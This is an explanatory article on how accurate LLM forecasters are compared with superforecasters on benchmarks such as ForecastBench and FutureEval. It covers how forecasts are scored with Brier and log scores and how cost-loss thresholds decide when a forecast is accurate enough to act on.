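# How accurate LLM forecasts must be for high-stakes decisions, and when people should check them

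## What is an LLM forecast, and how is its error measured?

An LLM forecast is the probability that a system built on a large language model (LLM) gives for a future event, such as an election result, an interest-rate decision, a disease outbreak or a war. An LLM is a program that has learned to generate language from huge amounts of text. Most of this work is judgmental forecasting, which draws on news articles, reports and experience. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, contrasts it with statistical forecasting, which fits a mathematical model to tables of past data. LLMs' most plausible advantage is in judgmental forecasting, because they can read text such as an outbreak report, which may change the outlook before any case count changes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and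 colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that current evidence does not establish that LLMs extrapolate series of numbers better than specialised models do.

### From a question to a probability

A forecast can be scored only if the question defines in advance what will count as a yes. Xu and colleagues formalise the task as a question that specifies an event, a criterion for deciding whether it happened and a date for that decision. The forecaster may use only information available before the forecast. One example is "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?", from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions about real events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used 100 such questions to test one of the simplest possible LLM forecasters, a model given a single instruction to state a probability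 between 0% and 100%. They then tried 37 other wordings on four models from 2024. None improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin, and two reduced it, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning.

Newer systems also search for evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that works in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step, the LLM chooses an action, such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and rewrites a short record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. It can submit a final probability whenever the evidence seems sufficient. The system runs this loop five times independently and combines the answers.

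Murphy traces forecasts on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run's forecast started at 50%, fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and jumped to 65% after the run found the US executive order changing the name. It stayed at 65% through several fruitless searches, then dropped to 28% at submission because the site used static map images that somebody would have to redraw. The other four runs missed this, and the average of all five was 57%, but the site did not make the change.

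Averaging did worse than the best run here, but nobody could have known in advance which run would be best. Alur and colleagues find that single runs are unstable, because a run may miss a key fact, start from the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen), or produce an odd answer by chance. There is also a mathematical reason to average, since the squared error of an average can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

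Developers disagree about how to combine the runs. Alur and colleagues pass them to a supervisor, another LLM that looks for disagreements and searches for facts that might settle them. They report better results than from a simple mean, but an LLM that only weighed the competing forecasts did worse than the mean because it gave outliers too much weight. Murphy tried a version of the supervisor method and found in preliminary tests that it did worse than a simple mean. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes another method. The LLM writes an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view, the system averages their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the average is critiqued before the final forecast is made.

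Many systems then correct the combined probability statistically. Alur and colleagues observe that LLMs give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. They correct this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts. They call this step essential, but Murphy found no clear overall gain from it with his main model. Whether the correction helps appears to depend on the model and the questions, so users cannot assume that a method that worked on one system will work on another.

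### Scoring the forecasts

A hypothetical health agency must decide whether to ship outbreak supplies to its districts. It uses an LLM to forecast the probability of an outbreak next month in each of four districts. One of the four has an outbreak that month.

| District | Forecast | Outbreak | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | yes | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| B | 70% | no | 0.49 | −1.20 |
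| C | 20% | no | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| D | 20% | no | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Average | | | 0.165 | −0.50 |

The average squared error is the Brier score. For N forecasts with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes oᵢ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not),

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For district B, that is ln 0.30, or −1.20. Higher log scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

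Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a forecasting platform, describes a plausible rule that lacks this property. The rule awards forecasters the probability they placed on the correct outcome. Under it, a forecaster predicting whether a fair die will show a six would expect 0.72 points for the honest answer of 17% and 0.80 for claiming 5%.

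The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that does not happen, the log score is −4.6 and the squared error is 0.980. At 99.9%, the log score falls to −6.9, while the squared error rises only to 0.998. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. However, a single forecast can dominate an average log score, and a probability of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus therefore limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

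Neither average shows whether a forecaster's errors come from poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is poor in the agency's example, because outbreaks followed half the 70% forecasts and none of the 20% forecasts. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The forecaster showed some discrimination, giving 70% to the district that had an outbreak and an average of 37% to the other three. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, since a forecaster who gives every district the long-run base rate has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

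### Error that no forecaster can remove

The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these components in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability given. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, Pₖ their stated probability, fₖ the share of them that the event followed, and s the base rate over all N forecasts. Then, in the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives,

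Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first sum is calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability. The second is discrimination, which they call resolution, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on the base rate, s. For the four districts, s is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.04 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.165, the score in the table.

A user can reduce the first sum by correcting the forecasts statistically. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to verifying weather forecasts, explain that such correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination. Replacing 70% with 50% and 20% with 0% in the example would cut the Brier score to 0.125, but two outcomes per group are too few to justify that correction. More generally, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that decomposing a finite sample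 overstates how much recalibration could achieve. An LLM may also give a figure such as 57% or 28% only once. Analysts then have to bin nearby probabilities, and Siegert notes that the three terms may no longer add up exactly to the score.

The base-rate term includes irreducible uncertainty, but a forecaster can score below it. Suppose half the districts have an outbreak risk of 10% and the other half 30%. The base rate is 20%, so s(1 − s) is 0.16. A forecaster who knows every district's risk exactly has no calibration error and a discrimination term of 0.01, and so scores 0.15 in the long run. Nobody with the same information can expect to do better. New information, such as laboratory samples showing which districts the disease has already reached, could lower the score by raising discrimination. An agency that required a Brier score of 0.10 in these districts would need better evidence,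 because improving the forecaster alone could not achieve it.

### Why a raw score is no standard

The base-rate term also makes scores from different domains incomparable. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1% and a forecaster gives it a 1% probability every time. The squared error is 0.9801 in one case out of a hundred and 0.0001 in the others, so the Brier score is 0.0099. That looks far better than the 0.165 above, even though the forecaster never gives a higher probability before the event happens.

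A second forecaster covers 1,000 districts, ten of which have outbreaks. It gives 30% to 60 districts, nine of which have an outbreak, and 0.1% to the remaining 940, which have one. An agency that shipped supplies to the 60 districts would have reached nine of the ten outbreaks. Yet the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0100, marginally worse than that of a constant 1% forecast. Only 15% of the districts given a 30% chance had outbreaks, and this overestimate worsens the score slightly more than separating high-risk from low-risk districts improves it.

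Analysts usually account for differences in difficulty by comparing a forecaster with a reference. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the reference was better. With the base rate as the reference, the four-district forecasts score 0.12, the constant 1% forecast scores exactly 0, and the forecaster that caught nine outbreaks scores −0.01. The skill score therefore shows that the constant forecast adds nothing to the base rate, but it doesn't measure the value of the other forecaster's warnings, which depends on how much harm missed outbreaks do and how much wasted shipments cost.

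Measured skill also depends on the reference forecast. Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor reference and recommends whatever forecast people would otherwise use. He illustrates this with predictions of European summer temperatures, scored by an analogue of the Brier score for quantities. The predictions had an average error score of 0.138, against 0.22 for the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.18 for a simple projection from the previous year. These figures give a skill of 37% relative to the long-run distribution and 23% relative to the projection.

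The Metaculus peer score uses other forecasters as the reference. It is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. The scores on a question always sum to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. They also depend on who else took part, so a high peer score among weak forecasters is weak evidence of accuracy.

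ForecastBench reports its results on another scale. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives 50 to a forecaster who always says 50%. The four districts score 59. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but scores 51. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. The index rewards exaggeration on a single question, but the distortion is already small with ten independent questions. It also shares the raw score's weakness, since the constant 1% forecast scores 90. The ForecastBench leaderboard partly compensates by adjusting for each question's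 estimated difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, that estimate is the squared error of the market price.

### High stakes and the people who check

Some ForecastBench questions are about chess players' ratings, and little depends on the answers. Xu and colleagues point out that the consequences of failure differ between domains, and that a delayed warning and an unprofitable trade can't be compared by forecast error alone. For setting an accuracy requirement, a domain is high-stakes when acting on a wrong forecast can cause losses that are large, irreversible, or much larger for one kind of mistake than the other. The health agency's decision has all three features. Sending supplies to a district without an outbreak wastes money and perhaps some stock, while failing to send them to a district with one may lead to deaths that a later shipment can't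 reverse.

Organisations often respond to such risks by promising that a person will be involved, which can mean several things. An analyst at the agency might review every forecast before anyone acts on it, and accept, change or reject it. An analyst might instead review only selected forecasts, such as those close to the probability at which the agency would ship. Or someone might monitor the system by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, and suspend it if it deteriorates. Monitoring comes too late for a forecast that has already misdirected a shipment, but it is the only one of these roles that can reveal poor calibration directly. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and an analyst reviewing a single forecast in advance has no outcome to compare it with.

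Published scores often describe forecasts that no person has reviewed. For example, a 2024 Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots barred owners from letting their own view of a question influence the bot's forecast, and from updating the bot after previewing its answers to open questions.

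## How accurate are LLM forecasters now?

By late 2026, the best LLM forecasters were about as accurate, on average, as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in public tournaments. The evidence comes mainly from two live comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval, in which people and systems gave probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes. Earlier claims of parity, from 2024 and 2025, mostly rested on backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened and could find the answer. For example, Alur and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.108 on ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, against 0.111 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. In live tournaments in the first half of 2025, however, top human forecasters still beat a team of the best bots by a wide margin.

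### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The best-known claim of parity comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using regularly updated data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates, which suits LLMs.

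The institute tested whether the leading systems differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so the institute calls these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though this does not prove that they are equally accurate.

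The gap between superforecasters and the best AI system is also small in absolute terms. Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a newspaper column from September 2026, gives ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for LLMs without special tuning. On the Brier Index, these correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 for the first two, 0.138 for ordinary people and about 0.15 for the untuned models. The claim that AI matches superforecasters therefore applies only to a few purpose-built systems. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, filters it, and combines forecasts from several models. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot should expect accuracy closer to the general public's, although Astral Codex Ten's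 *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised ones.

The comparison with superforecasters is indirect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Current systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the benchmark's difficulty adjustment. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's own squared error on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score, on newer questions, is −0.022. Cassi is the first AI system to lead the superforecasters on market questions, which means it beat recent prices by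 slightly more than they beat 2024 prices. The comparison is fair only if markets were about equally hard to beat in both periods.

The Forecasting Research Institute qualifies its claim similarly, warning that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. The evidence of superiority is stronger for dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores only those questions.

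### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts made by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed the claim later that month in *Not So Fast*. Its first objection is that ForecastBench's human score has been frozen since July 2024, while the AI systems compared with it keep improving.

How much this matters depends on whether superforecasters have improved since then. With the tools available in 2026, they might well beat the 2024 score. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by the start of December. In November, Astral Codex Ten was still citing the existing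 ForecastBench results and the Metaculus Cup as its evidence that AI had caught up.

The company also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The benchmark uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which captures some of the benefit of having many forecasters but not what they would have learned from each other's arguments. The 2024 score probably understates what a superforecaster team can do, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

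Good Judgment also criticises ForecastBench's choice of questions. Its clients ask about emerging risks and situations with little data, whereas ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company argues that these are effectively dataset questions, because anyone can settle them from sports databases or climate records. It has not found that LLMs match superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and says the sample is small.

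Some of the apparent change in Good Judgment's preferred comparison came from the scoring scale. Its April 2026 *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August, Dominus found them behind Cassi, by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters' score had fallen by 4.7 points, though their forecasts hadn't changed. The index adds the market's average squared error back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37% as new questions resolved. Cassi did overtake the superforecasters, since its adjusted score is better, but index values published on different dates can't be used to measure progress.

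### Forecasters that see the market price

Another problem is that forecasters answering the market questions see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If a bet that pays a dollar costs 36 cents, the price implies a probability of 36%, and a forecaster who submits 36% benefits from what the bettors know. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were forecasting independently.

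Simple models forecast much better when they are shown the market price. ForecastBench runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared the results. The models scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than saying 50% every time. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse. These baseline models lack the search tools of the tournament systems, and a system that can read the news would presumably score higher than 51.5 without the price.

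Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. The correction is needed because, among many forecasters with no real advantage, a few will look good by luck. Before the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the market. Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that could plausibly have had no advantage or disadvantage.

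Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled both out in advance. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it had the best score on largely the same data, so its selection may have been partly due to luck.

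The result for the 442 also needs qualifying, because some of them may have done no worse than the price they were shown. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with that price, but the adjusted score uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the displayed price). Someone who copied the displayed price would therefore fall short of the standard. In a simpler count, without a significance test, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than the displayed price.

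The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some relied on them, so this doesn't refute parity. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." But it does narrow the claim, because on market questions the best people and the best system have at most shown that they can slightly improve a good existing forecast. The health agency would have no such forecast to start from, since nobody runs a betting market on outbreaks in its districts.

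Betting records give some evidence that AI systems can find mistakes in market prices. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000 by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from prices on the prediction market Kalshi. But a few months of profit on one portfolio could easily be luck, and companies are more likely to publicise a gain than a loss.

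The Financial Times tested the same ability on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, where forecasting errors are expensive. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper backtested an AI system on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep later information out, and compared it with the market and with superforecasters. The AI matched the market but did not beat it. This may be because it drew on the market's own forecasts. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Superforecasters, however, have tended to beat the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* summarises an earlier Financial Times article that found them 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025.

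This is the clearest domain-specific evidence that superforecasters can still add something LLM forecasters do not. But the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year, so the comparison rests on few decisions. The example that Good Judgment emphasises also adds little support. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time before converging. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but moving from 92% to 100% lowered the squared error by only 0.006. Had it held rates, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible Brier score.

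### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments avoid several of the problems with ForecastBench. They use new human forecasts each time, and people and bots answer the same questions. The humans are ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on its platform and the clarity of their reasoning. In the Spring 2026 tournament, the Pros answered 99 questions sampled from the bots' larger set. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers.

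Metaculus combines the Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot get into the team through luck on the shared ones. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is the peer score with only two participants, so if the event happens, the bot team scores

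100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

A negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column converts each average score into the probability the bot team would have given to an outcome that the Pros gave 60%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bot team's equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
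| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) | 59.8% |

The Summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros for four tournaments, then closed nearly the whole gap within a year. The further change between Spring and Summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). Metaculus warns against calling the Spring result a tie, because the data can't establish that the true difference is zero. But the data do limit its likely size. The Spring interval runs from the bot team giving the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms, to giving it about 2% more. The whole interval lies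 above the average score of every earlier tournament.

When Good Judgment criticised ForecastBench, it pointed to FutureEval as a fairer comparison and noted that the Pros had won every round "by a large margin." In the Spring and Summer rounds since then, the Pros finished almost level with the LLMs, so FutureEval no longer supports Good Judgment's criticism. The results also weaken the objection about teamwork, since the Pros could discuss every question. However, a three-day window does not test revising forecasts over weeks or months, which Good Judgment considers very important.

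The Spring averages were close even though the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team's score against the Pros was −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, and +3.47 on the numerical questions. The samples are small, and Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight. Still, the numerical questions raised the bots' overall average, so it may overstate how well they do on yes-or-no questions like the health agency's.

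The bot team is also stronger than what most organisations would buy. It combines ten systems, mostly by competing developers, chosen after a qualifying round of about 200 questions. The best single bot in the Spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that season, and Wilson reports that four of ten did in the Summer. Adding more bots does not help by itself, since a team of all 274 Summer entrants scored −12.08. Simple systems have also fallen behind. Metaculus runs a set of bots that use one standard prompt with different LLMs. The best of these came second overall in Q2 2025 but 18th of 173 in Spring 2026.

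This difference between models and purpose-built systems is also why forecasts of when AI will catch up can mislead. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) used the trend for models with a standard prompt to project that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027. But a team of specialised bots came close to the Pros more than a year before that date.

The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place against people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. One developer, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the entries of four start-ups that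 had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval about the very best human forecasters, because people choose whether to enter and the total prize for human participants was only $5,000. It also rewarded entrants for how long their forecasts were close to the truth, which probably favours a program that can rerun its analysis whenever news appears. Before the final result, when AI agents already held five of the top ten places, Telling the Future described such contests as more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head competitions. But its author reversed his view from a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters.

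### What parity means for someone who must act

Parity matters most to an organisation that would otherwise ask a panel of excellent forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, a superforecaster forecast sometimes costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A health agency could hardly commission a human panel for every district every month, but it could run an LLM forecaster that often. For questions like those in the tournaments, it would have little reason to expect a human panel to be much more accurate.

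But few organisations have such a panel. The agency's alternative to an LLM might be an epidemiologist who knows the districts, or a statistical model that uses unpublished laboratory results. Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval compares LLM forecasters with these. Their questions also cover so many subjects that a system could match the Pros overall and still be worse on outbreaks. And the agency may want to know how many cases would follow if it did or did not send supplies. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten said that AI systems remain worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions of this kind.

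AI forecasts that matched those of the best human forecasters might still not be good enough to act on, because those forecasters make plenty of mistakes. The overall ForecastBench scores of the superforecasters and the best AI system correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered every question with either 11% or 89% would score about the same, and would be on the wrong side of 50% roughly one time in nine. That error rate would be excellent for some decisions, but whether it is good enough for the agency depends on how many of the errors would be missed outbreaks rather than wasted shipments.

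## How much error can a decision tolerate?

A decision can tolerate any forecast error that does not change what the decision-maker does. If the health agency would ship supplies to a district at either a 30% or a 60% chance of an outbreak, confusing the two does no harm. An error does harm when it moves the forecast across the probability at which the agency would start to ship. That probability depends on the cost of a shipment and the losses from an outbreak the agency hasn't prepared for, and meteorologists have a simple rule for calculating it.

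### The cost-loss rule

The rule goes back at least to work by the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out for someone who can pay a cost C for a precaution that prevents a loss L. Paying costs C whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so if the event has probability p, the average cost of doing nothing is pL. The precaution is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, which means when

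p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. It depends on the user's situation, not the forecaster, so two people with the same forecast can be right to make different decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the rule to problems such as whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. They note that the loss can include human suffering, but only if the user can put a number on it.

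Suppose a shipment costs the health agency 1 unit and an outbreak in a district without supplies costs 50. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. Outbreaks have a base rate of 1% per district per month. Without a forecast, the agency should not ship, because it would spend 1 unit to prevent an average loss of 0.5 units.

With a 2% threshold, 49 of every 50 shipments made at exactly that probability would go to districts without an outbreak. Low thresholds like this are common where precautions cost much less than the losses they could prevent, because such precautions can be worth taking even when a loss is unlikely. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

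Precautions often prevent only part of the loss. If a precaution averts an amount A, the threshold becomes C/A. Supplies that prevented only half the harm of an outbreak would avert 25 units, so the agency should ship them only if the probability of an outbreak exceeds 4%. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. It is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack exceeds 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

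### Errors that cross the threshold

Assume again that supplies prevent the whole loss. In one district the true chance of an outbreak is 5%, but the forecaster gives 1%. The agency does not ship, so its expected loss is 2.5 units instead of the 1 unit it would have spent on shipping. The error raises the expected loss by 1.5 units but adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, which rises by the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance.

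| True chance | Forecast | Agency ships? | Extra expected cost | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | no | 1.5 | 0.0016 |
| 60% | 70% | yes | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10% | yes | 0.5 | 0.0081 |
| 2.5% | 1.9% | no | 0.25 | 0.000036 |

The second error adds over six times as much to the Brier score as the first, but it costs the agency nothing.

If q is the true chance of an outbreak, a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold costs L × |q − C/L|. The forecast does not appear in this formula, so for the district with a 5% risk, a forecast of 1.9% costs as much as a forecast of 0%. An unnecessary shipment costs at most 1 unit, whereas withholding supplies from a district that is certain to have an outbreak costs 49.

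A good enough Brier score would limit the agency's losses, but the guarantee is weak. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) derives a bound on the extra cost per decision. For the Brier score, the bound is L√d, where d is the amount by which the forecaster's expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who knows the true chances. It holds because an error can cross the threshold only if it is at least as large as the distance from the true chance to the threshold. To guarantee an extra cost of no more than 0.1 units per district, the agency would need d to be at most 0.000004.

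Errors nearly this small can be expensive. Suppose that 40% of districts have an outbreak risk of 2.5% and the rest have none, which gives the usual base rate of 1%. If the forecaster gives 1.9% to the risky districts and 0% to the others, its Brier score rises by about 0.000014. The agency then never ships, and spends an average of 0.5 units per district when it could have spent 0.4. This raises its costs by a quarter, although the difference in accuracy is too small for any leaderboard to detect.

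### The expense of acting on forecasts

The agency cannot calculate its losses this way in practice, because nobody knows the true chance for each district. It can instead count what happened after its decisions. The hit rate, H, is the share of outbreaks for which the forecast called for a shipment. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of outbreak-free cases for which it did so. If s is the base rate, the expected expense per decision is

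E = s(1 − H)L + sHC + (1 − s)FC.

The three terms are the losses from missed outbreaks, the cost of supplies sent to districts that had outbreaks, and the cost of supplies sent to districts that did not.

Suppose the agency ships supplies whenever its LLM forecaster gives an outbreak more than a 2% chance, and this rule has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. In 1,000 forecasts, each for one district and month, there would be ten outbreaks. Supplies would reach eight of them, at a cost of 8 units, and the two missed outbreaks would cost 100. Another 99 shipments would go to districts without outbreaks, at a cost of 99. The total is 207 units, or 0.207 per decision.

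| Policy | Expected expense per decision |
|---|---|
| Always ship | 1.00 |
| Never ship | 0.50 |
| Use the LLM forecasts | 0.207 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.01 |

Richardson measures the benefit of forecasts by their relative value. This is the amount they save compared with the cheaper of always acting and never acting, divided by the amount perfect foresight would save. For the agency it is (0.5 − 0.207)/(0.5 − 0.01), or about 0.60. A negative value would mean the agency did better without the forecasts.

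These forecasts cut the expense by 59% although 99 of the 107 shipments went to districts without an outbreak. They could be considerably worse and still be useful. Setting the expected expense below 0.5 and rearranging gives

F < 0.495H.

With a hit rate (H) of 0.8, the agency could accept a false-alarm rate (F) of up to 39.6%. In general, when the base rate is below the threshold t = C/L, F/H must be less than the odds of the base rate divided by the odds of the threshold, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). For this agency, that means more than 2% of shipments must reach an outbreak. This is a minimum requirement, since it only ensures that using the forecasts is better than never shipping. If the agency already has analysts, the forecasts must improve on their decisions.

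The result also depends on the base rate. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same but the base rate rose to 2%, the relative value would reach 0.70. Richardson shows that value peaks when the base rate equals C/L, where it is H − F. At a base rate of 4% the value would be 0.49, and at about 0.25% the forecasts would have no value. A test during an epidemic season may therefore be a poor guide to the forecasts' value in a quiet one. An online guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, adds that users may get less value than past results suggest if conditions change, or if they chose their threshold from too small a sample.

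The expense calculation also shows that the earlier forecaster for 1,000 districts is useful, although its Brier score was slightly worse than that of a constant 1% forecast. At a 2% threshold, the agency would ship to the 60 districts forecast at 30% and miss one outbreak, for an expense of 0.11 per district and a relative value of about 0.80. With the constant forecast, it would never ship, and its expense would be 0.5 per district. The forecaster's main fault, giving 30% where 15% would have been right, is harmless here because both figures are far above 2%.

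The agency would lose all this benefit if it asked only whether an outbreak was more likely than not. Richardson found a similar effect in rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a C/L of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no benefit to those with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts served a much wider range of users because each user could act at a different threshold.

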